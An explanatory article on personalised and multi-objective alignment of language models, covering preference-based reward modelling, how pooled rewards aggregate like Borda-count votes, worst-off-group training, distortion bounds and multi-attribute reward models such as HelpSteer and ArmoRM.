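# Personalised and multi-objective alignment of language models

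## What is personalised and multi-objective alignment?

Personalised alignment and multi-objective alignment are two families of methods for training a language model so that what counts as a good response can differ from user to user. Developers usually collect people's judgements of a model's responses, pool them into a single score, and train the model to produce responses that score well. Multi-objective methods split the score into several, such as helpfulness and brevity, and let somebody decide how much each one counts. Personalised methods try to find out what a particular user wants. The two families overlap a good deal, and one short formula describes much of both.

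### Training for a single audience

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure before proposing a shortcut. A developer starts with a model already trained on examples of good answers. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a preference pair. Developers ask for choices instead of scores partly because choosing is easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. In some tasks, their raters found comparing easier than scoring, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

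The next job is to turn choices into scores. Write x for the prompt, y for a response and r(x, y) for the reward, a number that stands for how good the response is. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links the reward to the choice:

P(person picks y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

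Nobody observes r directly, so the developer trains a reward model to estimate it. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a last layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to maximise the probability of the choices people made. The loss for each preference pair is −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Then comes the language model itself. Researchers call it a policy when they treat it as a rule, written π(y | x), that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Training looks for the policy that maximises

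E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for leaving the starting model π_ref: KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the price of moving away. Without the penalty the policy could drift towards odd responses that the reward model has never seen and scores badly, or collapse into giving the same high-scoring response every time. The problem has an exact solution:

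π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

So the best policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Summing over every possible response to find Z(x) would take too much computation, so developers approximate this policy by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward.

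Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, as β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term in Z(x). That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, so the developer can put the policy's probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

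These formulas have no symbol for the user. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) liken this practice to assuming a single user whose preferences are the average of everyone's. Training with one reward model fitted to all judgements together is single-audience alignment.

### One prompt and three responses

Suppose somebody asks a model how vaccines work. Response A is a long technical explanation, response B is one plain sentence, and response C is a paragraph of moderate depth and length. Each response gets separate scores for depth and brevity, which are called reward dimensions. A user's preference weights set how much each dimension counts. In this example, they are two non-negative numbers that sum to 1. A response's reward is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the corresponding weight.

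| Response | Depth | Brevity | Reward at weights (0.8, 0.2) | Reward at weights (0.5, 0.5) | Reward at weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, the user who cares mostly about depth picks A over B 86% of the time, and the user with the opposite weights does so 14% of the time. If we pool the choices of equal numbers of both users, A and B look equally good. Suppose the starting model gives each response a probability of one third. With β = 1, the best policy for the user who prefers depth produces A 68% of the time, C 21% and B 11%. With β = 0.3, it produces A 98% of the time. A lower β fits the policy more closely to the user but reduces variety.

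C never comes first, because it scores 1.2 whatever the weights, while the better of A and B scores at least 1.5. But neither A nor B beats C on both dimensions, so C belongs to the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that can't be improved on one dimension without loss on another. A person might well want C. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example about mining. One site yields only the first mineral, another yields only the second, and a third yields some of both but less overall. If the owner prefers the mixed site, say to keep different clients partly satisfied, there may be no weighted sum that reproduces that preference.

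### A shared formula

For all that, the weighted sum is the workhorse of both literatures. In general form it reads

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) is the list of scores that a response receives, the same for everyone, and w_u is the list of weights that belongs to user u. For response A, φ is (3, 0). The dot means multiply the matching entries and add. What separates one method from another is largely where φ and w come from.

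In multi-objective alignment, the developer usually defines φ first, by naming the dimensions and obtaining a scorer for each. The weights also come from outside. For example, a user might set them with a slider, or a company might fix them for its product. The task is to make the model's behaviour follow whatever weights it is given.

Personalised alignment often begins with neither the scoring functions φ nor the users' weights. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learn both together from preference pairs labelled with the identity of the person who chose. This is called reward factorisation, and the learned scoring functions are called base reward functions. When a new user arrives, the system keeps the shared functions fixed and estimates only that user's weights, which Shenfeld and colleagues do with 10 to 20 well-chosen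 questions. Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind use nearly the same construction. Beyond ordinary preference data, the method needs only an anonymous label for each rater, which developers can easily record when they collect judgements.

In some mixed cases, a developer names the dimensions and the system infers the weights from the user's choices. The reverse, setting weights by hand for learned dimensions, is awkward because learned dimensions have no names, so people would have little idea what each weight controls. Learned dimensions also aren't unique. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that one can blend the base functions into new ones and adjust every user's weights to compensate without changing any of the rewards.

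Some personalised methods don't use a weighted sum. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the field more generally, using a reward r(x, y, u) that may depend on the user u in any way, and a best policy for each user under that reward. The weighted sum is a special case, with the advantage that each new user adds only a few numbers.

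Developers still need a way to make a personal reward change what the model writes. Training a separate model for each person is mostly impractical, since Shenfeld and colleagues report that it usually takes thousands of judgements per user, and all those models must also be trained and stored. Developers can instead train a single preference-conditioned policy, which takes the user's preference weights as an input. Or they can leave the policy unchanged and use best-of-N, in which the model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), a recent development of reward factorisation, supports both training and best-of-N.

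### A user, a group or a compromise

The u in the formula can be a group instead of one person. Xie and colleagues note that a single user seldom gives enough feedback to learn from, and that systems often do better by also using feedback from people with similar tastes. A per-group model has one set of weights for, say, all the readers of a medical forum. It learns faster than a per-user model but misses differences between members. The broadest option is a single compromise, with one set of weights for everybody. In the vaccine case, weights of (0.5, 0.5) give A and B the same score, and whichever one the model chooses, half of an evenly divided audience would have preferred the other.

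These targets call for different evidence. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) survey work on representing disagreement across populations, which they call pluralistic alignment, and treat personalisation as a related problem. In their hypothetical example, two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two figures matches the overall 50% exactly but gets both groups badly wrong. A system can likewise fit a group's average and still misjudge most of its members. Predicting one person's choices accurately also does not show that a system represents the population.

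### Changing the reward or describing the user

A simpler way to get different answers for different people is to tell the model something about them. If the prompt says "I am a nurse", the model may well write response A. But this changes the prompt x and leaves the reward r the same, so the ranking of responses is the same for everyone who types those words, including a nurse who would prefer a one-sentence answer. If the reward changes from person to person, the system will rank responses differently for two people even when they send identical prompts.

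Both routes count as personalisation in the literature. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, sort methods by where they hold information about the user: in the prompt text, a vector inside the model, extra trained parameters, or a tailored workflow of several model calls. (They also hold that personal preferences should operate only within limits set by universal values such as harmlessness.) Prompting needs no training and adapts at once, and it seems sufficient for a stated wish like "keep it short". According to Xie and colleagues, its weaknesses are that prompts are limited in length and tend to contain a static picture of the user. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model given a demographic label may respond with a stereotype instead of what members of the group actually prefer.

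A preference-conditioned policy can look like ordinary prompting, because it may receive the weights on its objectives as words in the prompt. The difference is that during its training, the reward changed along with those weights.

### Where the ideas came from

Most of this framework, including the vector of rewards, the weights and the Pareto front, comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which predates chatbots. Roijers and colleagues observe that if the weights are known beforehand and the sum is linear, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a single reward. Special methods are useful when the weights arrive later, or when the people deciding cannot put their priorities into numbers and would rather choose from a range of finished policies. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) makes a more political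 case for keeping objectives separate. An engineer who combines electricity generation and flood protection into one reward for a reservoir is guessing at priorities that a government should set. People also change their minds, and a system with separate objectives can switch policy without retraining. Both arguments apply almost unchanged to language models, except that a chatbot has millions of users who disagree with each other.

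Learning the dimensions from data comes from collaborative filtering, which shops and film services use to predict a customer's tastes from other customers' ratings. A common version fills in a large table of users' ratings of items by treating it as the product of two much smaller tables, one describing users and the other items. Shenfeld and colleagues replace the items with pairs of responses and the ratings with recorded choices, and take their starting values from a standard factorisation of that table. Guan and colleagues point out that the analogy is limited because search engines and recommenders rank existing items, whereas a language model has to compose the item.

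The practice of asking one person a series of paired questions came from robotics. Researchers there wrote the reward as w · φ, coded the features φ by hand and learned each user's weights w from choices between two short trajectories. The weakness of this method was its reliance on hand-coded features. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) used hand-coded features for lane-keeping, speed, heading and avoiding collisions, and asked 15 licensed drivers which of two simulated manoeuvres they preferred. They then trained a small neural network to learn one extra feature from each driver's answers. Predictions on new questions improved for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best.

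## What is lost when one reward stands for everyone?

A developer who trains for a single audience settles on an answer before knowing who will read it. Barreto and colleagues compare this to a game. There are two possible responses to a prompt. A user turns up at random, and the player scores a point if that user prefers the response the player picked. Write z for the probability that a particular user prefers the first response, and E for the average over users. A player who has to pick before the user turns up should back the more popular response every time, and earns on average

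max(E z, 1 − E z)

A player who can meet the user first should back that user's favourite, and earns

E max(z, 1 − z)

The player who waits never earns less than the player who can't. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model that always gives the popular answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while one that gives each answer as often as people prefer it leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. If everyone has a firm preference, so that z is 1 or 0, the player who waits earns 1 and the player who can't wait earns 0.51.

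The same 51% could also come from a population in which everyone is nearly indifferent, with z = 0.51. Both players then score 0.51, so knowing the user gives no advantage. The gain is zero whenever everyone prefers the same option, even if some prefer it much more strongly than others. If half the users have z = 0.9 and the other half have z = 0.6, both players score 0.75. A personal reward helps only where people's favourites differ, and a pooled percentage can't show whether they do.

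In the vaccine example, suppose 60% of users care only about depth and 40% only about brevity. Each user's reward is the response's score on the dimension that user cares about.

| What the model does | Reward for the 60% who want depth | Reward for the 40% who want brevity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A (long) | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Always gives B (one sentence) | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Always gives C (in between) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
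| Flips a coin between A and B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gives each user their favourite | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Always giving A has the highest average of any single answer, but 40% of users get nothing from it. The last row assumes that the system knows which kind of user it has. If it instead guesses, with probability q of being right, and gives A or B to match, users get 3q on average. That is better than always giving A if q is above 0.6 and worse if q is below 0.6.

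### Pooled choices add up like votes

A developer can't compute these averages directly, and a reward model trained on the choices of people who disagree does not necessarily learn their average reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what it learns instead. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, or human error.

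They prove that the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that it wins a comparison, averaged over all its rivals. The proof assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any reward. It covers the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with or without a penalty on large rewards, as long as the loss has a minimum.

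The reason is short. Leaving the penalty aside, the loss reaches its minimum when, for every response a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

where p(a, c) is the share of choices in which a beats c, and both sums run over a's rivals. The wins that the reward model predicts for a response have to add up to the wins that raters gave it. The left side rises with r(a), so a response with more wins in total ends up with a higher reward.

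Suppose that 55% of raters rank three other responses in the order P, Q, R, that 45% rank them Q, R, P, and that everyone always picks the one they rank higher.

| Response | Wins against P | Wins against Q | Wins against R | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Q | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| R | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Q gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers P to Q. Q may be a decent compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 45% rank P last. But no one chose to compromise, and the outcome depends on R, which has no chance of winning. Without R in the comparisons, P beats Q by 55 to 45 and gets the higher reward. The bad responses in the training set can therefore affect which good response the policy learns to give.

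A Borda count also ignores how much people care, because it uses only the order in which each person ranks the responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, and say so when the company asks for feedback. The chatbot therefore mentions it less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for students who need to know how they could afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that weighting people by how strongly they feel is also risky, because it gives the most influence to those with the most extreme preferences.

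Pooling can even favour a response that loses on both majority vote and average value. In another of their constructions, 60% of people value one response at 10 and the rest value it at 0. This response has by far the highest average and beats each of its two rivals 60 to 40. Yet one rival, which most people value at 3, has a higher Borda count because it wins 90% of its comparisons with the other rival, which is valued at 2.

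No algorithm can recover the average from such choices in general. Suppose half the population gains 3 from seeing one response instead of another, while the other half loses 1. The average effect is +1. If instead half gains 1 and the other half loses 3, the average effect is −1. If people simply pick what they prefer, their choices split evenly in both cases, so the data can't distinguish the two.

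### Tactical raters and contested responses

Under a Borda count, voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence a model have the same incentive. In the case of P, Q and R, the 55% could pretend to prefer R to Q. If they all did so, Q's average win rate would fall from 72.5% to 45%, R's would rise to 50%, and P would win with 55%. P would win even if only slightly more than 35% of all raters did this. The argument is theoretical, and raters paid by the hour may not care enough to misreport. The incentive matters more where a company learns from its own customers, who will live with the result.

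The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of one number. In one version the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every response, and the probability that a beats b becomes

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version, the reward model spreads its probability over ten evenly spaced reward values. A wide spread marks a response about which the judgements conflict. For a whole dataset, they compute r², the share of the variation in reward that the response itself accounts for. The remainder comes from hidden context.

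They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts tended to reveal which instruction the rater had followed, so they hid it by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. With the mean-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 on the mixture. The method therefore detected that information was missing, without access to the instructions.

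Then they collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs, and the ten-value model did so in 32.1%. When they instead scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range, the ten-value model's figure fell to 13.4%, so the improvement came entirely from pessimism about contested responses. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful response to harmless prompts was still 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. They tested only reward models, not chatbots trained on them, and the disagreement they introduced was between two instructions, which may be easier to detect than a difference between two people's tastes.

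This kind of pessimism doesn't give users what they individually want. In the vaccine example, A and B are each worth nothing to some users, so a cautious scorer with accurate ranges would choose C. The mean-and-spread formula also treats the rewards of two responses as independent, even though in the example whoever likes A dislikes B.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who wants a single policy could also use a different voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that some rules need only the pairwise win rates. One is Copeland's rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats head to head. Copeland's rule would select P, the last choice of 45% of raters.

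A more thorough repair is to find the groups first and then look after whichever one is doing worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with what they call an impossibility result. It concerns the gap between two policies as one group would score them: the best policy for that group, and the policy trained on everyone's pooled choices. They prove that the gap is at least a constant times

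ε · (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of the other groups. The smaller and more distinctive the group, the more it must lose. "Impossibility" is a strong word for this. The bound shows that a policy built on one pooled reward can't be ideal for every group, and any other single policy faces the same problem if the groups want different things. What can change is how the loss falls.

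To find the groups, Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models and alternate between two steps. They assign each rater to the reward model that gives that rater's choices the highest joint probability, then retrain each model on its raters' choices. The procedure needs a label for each rater, and the developer has to fix the number of groups in advance. In their test, GPT-4 simulated 60 raters from two groups, and after four rounds every rater was in the correct group.

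Training then looks for

max over policies of [ min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

At each step the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the policy slightly to raise that group's reward. In a small demonstration, GPT-2 was trained to write film reviews from two sets of synthetic preferences, 80% for positive sentiment and 20% for brevity. Training on the pooled data produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority. The worst-off-group objective produced reviews that were both positive and short. These two preferences don't conflict, so this is close to the best case for the method.

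A larger experiment used Tulu 2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of simulated groups. The table shows the results for one pair. Accuracy is how often the pooled reward model predicted a group's choices. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by a group's preferences, chose the trained policy's answer over the original model's.

| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
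|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Worst-off group | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 2:1, the pooled reward model already predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than chance. The policy trained for the worst-off group serves both groups well, and the other two pairs of groups show the same pattern. But Chakraborty and colleagues ran their clustering on raters drawn evenly from the two groups, so the 1:1 row is the natural comparison. Compared with that row, the second group gained 8, 2 and 3 percentage points in the three pairs. Each win rate comes from 50 prompts, so a difference of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance.

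In the vaccine example, there is no response that both groups love. C guarantees everyone 1.2. A coin flip between A and B gives each group an expected 1.5, which makes it the best single policy under the worst-off-group objective. Its average is also 1.5, which is 0.3 less than always giving A. But on any given question, half of the users in each group get the answer they have no use for, which is the unhappiness that Barreto and colleagues complained of. Someone who prefers a tolerable answer every time would choose C, but an objective based on expected reward does not account for that preference.

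### How far from the best average?

Perhaps equality between groups is too much to ask, and a single policy need only do well by users on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how badly a method can fail even at that. They define its distortion as

(best average utility that any policy could reach) / (average utility of the policy that the method produces)

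in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users can end up with half of what was achievable. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses by a Bradley-Terry model of their own, picking a over b with probability σ(k(u(a) − u(b))). The number k says how reliably people pick what they prefer. At k = 5, someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of cases.

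If each user contributes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about 1.08 at k = 1, 2.5 at k = 5 and 5 at k = 10. The proof rests on a population that is easy to build. Let k be 5. One special response is worth 1 to 20% of people and nothing to the other 80%. Every other response is worth 0.1 to the 80% and nothing to the 20%. The special response has an average utility of 0.2 and the others 0.08. But the small, nearly random preferences of the many cancel the firm preferences of the few, and the special response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The ordinary responses also split evenly among themselves. All the data look like coin flips, and with many responses to choose from, a developer has almost no chance of picking out the one that is 2.5 times better.

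The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably. People make fewer mistakes when they strongly prefer one option, so their error rate indicates how strong their preferences are, but if they never make mistakes, their choices show only how they rank the options.

Standard training does worse than this floor. Gölz and colleagues treat reinforcement learning from a pooled reward model and DPO together because the two are equivalent in their analysis. If there is no limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model, the distortion is at least about k when k is large, which is twice the floor, and at most of order k². With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in k. This happens when most training comparisons involve a response that the policy hardly ever gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons well at the expense of a rarer pair, which contains the responses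 the policy can actually choose between. The problem may be milder if developers draw the comparisons from the same distribution as the starting model's responses, but Gölz and colleagues leave that case open.

Nash learning from human feedback does reach the floor, with or without the limit on movement. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in head-to-head choices across the population. But its guarantee covers only the average. In the vaccine example, A beats both B and C head to head, so without the limit, Nash learning gives everybody A.

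The floor depends on each person giving only one anonymous comparison. With enough comparisons from one identified person, a developer could estimate that person's utilities, up to a constant, and would know how strong their preferences are. So a record of who chose what is useful even to a developer who wants the same policy for everyone.

### Different answers for different groups

An option between one policy for everyone and one for each person is to vary answers by what the system already knows about a user, such as account settings or saved instructions. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method for groups that the developer names in advance and that may overlap. If parents and remote workers are both groups, a parent who works from home belongs to both but can receive only one answer. Training a separate policy for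 every combination of groups would leave little data for each. The algorithm instead keeps one candidate policy per group, mixes the candidates that apply to the current user, and updates all of them from that user's single comparison.

They prove that, with enough data, every group gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If the members of a group share a favourite response and the policy can move far enough to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Suppose there are two equally common types of user, and each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed policy then averages 0.5, while a policy that can see the user's type can average 1. But if the known facts about users are unrelated to their preferences, conditioning on them can't improve the worst case.

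Brodkey and colleagues tested their groupwise method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, from which they simulated one comparison per person. They grouped people by traits including age, gender, coffee expertise and working from home. They measured each group's distortion against its own best fixed mix of coffees and recorded the figure for the worst-served group. This averaged 1.08 for their method, 1.28 for Nash learning on the pooled data, and 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random, with no training. Training on the pooled data raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than random service did. The study is rare in this literature for using real people's preferences, though choosing coffee is quite different from judging conversation. In a parallel test with text, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing sixteen personas.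 The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with the groupwise method and 1.36 with pooled Nash learning.

### When pooling is the better choice

When every user has the same preferences, one reward is enough. Barreto and colleagues show, as part of their error bound for user-specific reward models, that a model that can tell users apart then predicts no better and may need more examples to do equally well.

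Pooling is also right when the disagreement is mostly noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model ranks responses by their true average utility if the deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and if that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Random errors by tired raters would qualify if they were similar in size for every response. The vaccine example does not qualify, because users differ sharply about A and B but agree about C.

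Treating noise as taste gives some users worse responses. Suppose that everyone prefers the same response but picks the other one by mistake 25% of the time. A system that asks each user once and follows the answer will serve the worse response to a quarter of them. If it asks each user three times and follows the majority, it will still serve the worse response to about 16%. A system that pools a thousand answers will almost never choose the worse response.

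A developer therefore needs to know why raters disagree as well as how much. When GPT-3.5 judged pairs from the Anthropic dataset by the same criterion as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this as similar to the agreement between researchers and raters when the dataset was made. This is low, since two judges picking at random would agree 50% of the time, and it has at least two possible explanations. If every pair has one truly better response and each judge independently finds it about 75% of the time, they will agree on 63% of pairs, and pooling their judgments is the right solution. Agreement will also be 63% if judges always agree on 26% of pairs and have firm, opposite tastes on half of the rest, but in that case pooling discards those tastes.

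Some published gains also depend on using only examples on which people differ. In experiments on existing preference datasets, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten reward models as stand-ins for users. The models agreed so much that the team removed every example on which two or fewer differed from the majority. The advantage they then found for personal rewards applies to contested prompts and gives little indication of how common such prompts are.

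A developer can test whether disagreement between people reflects preference or noise by asking the same people to judge the same comparison twice. If one person's two answers match no more often than two different people's answers do, there is no individual preference to learn from that comparison. If people mostly repeat their own answers but still disagree with each other, a single reward trained on everyone's answers discards real differences in preference.

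## Into which dimensions can a reward be divided?

If people's disagreement reflects real preferences, a developer who wants to act on it has to work out what people disagree about. In the formula r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y), that means choosing the scores in φ. The developer can name the dimensions and pay people to rate responses on each one, extract the dimensions from ordinary preference pairs, or write them as criteria for a language model to score.

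### Naming the dimensions in advance

The best-known division, used in Anthropic's dataset, is between helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, complained that researchers had defined safety thoroughly but treated helpfulness as whatever raters preferred. A model trained on such choices may learn only that raters prefer long answers. The NVIDIA team asked about 200 American raters to score responses from 0 to 4 for overall helpfulness and for four attributes that might explain it. Correctness means that a response contains all the relevant facts and no errors. Coherence means that it is clear and consistent. Complexity is how much expertise someone would need to write it, and verbosity is how much detail it contains. The dataset has 37,120 rated responses.

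Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used about 1,000 raters for the next version, *HelpSteer2*, with at least three rating each response. The table describes the 21,362 responses kept in the dataset.

| Attribute | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between raters (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
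| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Cohen's κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It tends to be low when scores hardly vary, which may partly explain the low value for coherence.

To train a policy, the team had to combine the scores into a single number. They used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, because this sum best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Complexity and verbosity got no weight. A later dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), collects human preferences across more tasks and languages, but the original attributes remain in use. For example, *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering a model's behaviour without training it, is designed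 to increase helpfulness and coherence and reduce verbosity.

### ArmoRM: nineteen scores and a gate

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, combined eight rated datasets to train a reward model called ArmoRM. It has 19 dimensions: the five from HelpSteer, five from the UltraFeedback dataset, five for computer code, one for safety and three general quality scores.

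They began with an existing reward model of 8 billion parameters and removed its last layer. What remains turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, an embedding, written here as h(x, y). They froze this part and trained a new linear layer W to predict the ratings by least squares:

minimise Σ ‖W · h(x, y) − ratings‖²

Ratings contain more information than choices, which record only which response was better. A response rated 5 against one rated 1 yields the same preference pair as a response rated 3 against one rated 2. But the datasets used different scales, so the team converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1. Each response had ratings from only some of the datasets, so the sum skips missing ratings. The team also kept HelpSteer's helpfulness separate from UltraFeedback's, because different judges had followed different instructions.

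Most of the resulting scores rose with verbosity, so any sum with non-negative weights would have favoured long answers. The team therefore subtracted some of the verbosity score from each of the others:

r′_i = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity

They chose λ_i to make the corrected score uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback. For ordinary correlation, λ_i = ρ_i · s_i / s_verbosity, where ρ_i is the correlation between the two scores and the s terms are their standard deviations. They used rank correlation, which has no such simple formula. Removing the correlation with verbosity makes sense if length is a bias, but it makes less sense for the two readers in the vaccine example, who disagree about length.

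Finally, a small neural network called a gate takes the embedding of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights g(x) that sum to 1. The final reward is g(x) · r′. The gate is meant to give safety a large weight when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and a small one when the user wants help with algebra. The team trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, after multiplying the rewards by a scale factor that started at 100. Without the scale factor, rewards between 0 and 1 would be too close together to predict any choice with confidence.

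ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built from and 89.3 for a model about 40 times larger. The team did not compare the gate with fixed weights, so the improvement could equally come from the ratings or the extra preference data. The gate depends on the prompt x but not on the user u, so two people who send the same prompt get the same weights. ArmoRM is therefore a single-audience reward model whose parts a developer can inspect.

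### Extracting dimensions from preference pairs

Attribute ratings are expensive, while plain preference pairs are plentiful. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, tried to get several dimensions out of 550,000 such pairs. For each pair they computed the difference between the two embeddings:

z = h(x, preferred) − h(x, rejected)

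Luo and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to these differences, which finds the direction in which a cloud of points is most spread out, then the most spread-out direction at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of the matrix Σ = E[z zᵀ]. Each one defines a scoring function v_k · h(x, y), so an embedding of 2,048 numbers yields 2,048 possible reward dimensions. They used the 100 with the greatest spread and called the result a decomposed reward model. The analysis does not show which end of a direction people prefer, so both v_k and −v_k are candidates.

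Luo and colleagues argue that the directions of greatest spread reflect preference because ordinary reward training approximately leads to the same eigenvectors. Their derivation, however, seems to contain a sign error. They centre the differences so that z averages zero, approximate 1 − σ(t) by ½ + ct, and arrive at the condition Σw = (2α/c)w, where α is a positive penalty on large weights. Since c is −¼ and Σ has no negative eigenvalues, the only solution is w = 0. Centring has removed the average difference between preferred and rejected responses, which is what pooled training mostly learns from. The case for the method therefore rests on its results.

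The team investigated what each component meant by using it as a reward model on pairs sorted by category. With embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter reward model, component 9 did best on humour (96.4%, against 69.0% for a single reward trained on the same embeddings) and user-friendliness (79.8% against 50.6%). Component 12 did best on storytelling (82.5% against 66.2%) and linguistic creativity (88.5% against 81.7%). These labels are loose, because one component covers both humour and user-friendliness and the team did not examine the components by hand. The team also used the test data to pick the best of 100 components for each category, which exaggerates how well any one component matches its label. If a category has 80 pairs, the best of 100 scorers guessing at random will typically reach about 64%, so luck alone can't explain the 96.4% on humour.

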